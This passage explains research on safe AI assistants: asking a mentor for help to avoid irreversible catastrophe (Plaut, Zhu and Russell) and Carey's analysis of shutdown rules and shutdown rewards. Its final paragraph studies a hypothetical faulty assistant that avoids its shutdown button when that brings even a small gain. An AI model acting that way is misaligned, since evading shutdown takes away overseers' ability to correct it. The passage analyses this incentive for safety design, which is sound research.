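This works even if the assistant's estimates are badly calibrated, so it is useful against overconfidence. However, bad estimates make the assistant ask more questions. If they don't distinguish harmful actions from safe ones at all, the assistant has to ask about roughly 95% of the safe ones too. The guarantee also no longer holds when the assistant meets situations unlike those in the record, and records of serious harm are usually short.

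An assistant in unfamiliar situations can't escape this trade-off entirely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that makes a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm. Like the assistant in the original game, the agent never sees its reward, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Because a single disaster can't be undone, they multiply the chances of avoiding disaster at each step instead of adding up rewards. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through them all.

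They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, their algorithm's rate of asking and its added risk of catastrophe both approach zero over time. The algorithm compares situations by distance instead of updating a belief, so it avoids the computation that Bayesian inference requires. However, the designer has to list in advance the kinds of pattern the mentor might follow, and this list too could omit the right one.

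Carey would put the hard-coded shutdown rule in a separate module that is small enough for its designers to verify and can override everything else. The rule involves no routine questions, but it protects people only if someone notices a problem in time.

The assistant must also have no reason to get around the shutdown button, and this is difficult to arrange. Carey shows that a large reward for shutting down makes the assistant shut down even when it is working properly, and the human loses its help. A reward exactly equal to what the assistant expected from continuing works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off. If avoiding the button brings even a tiny gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, the faulty assistant avoids it and the loss of 50 returns.
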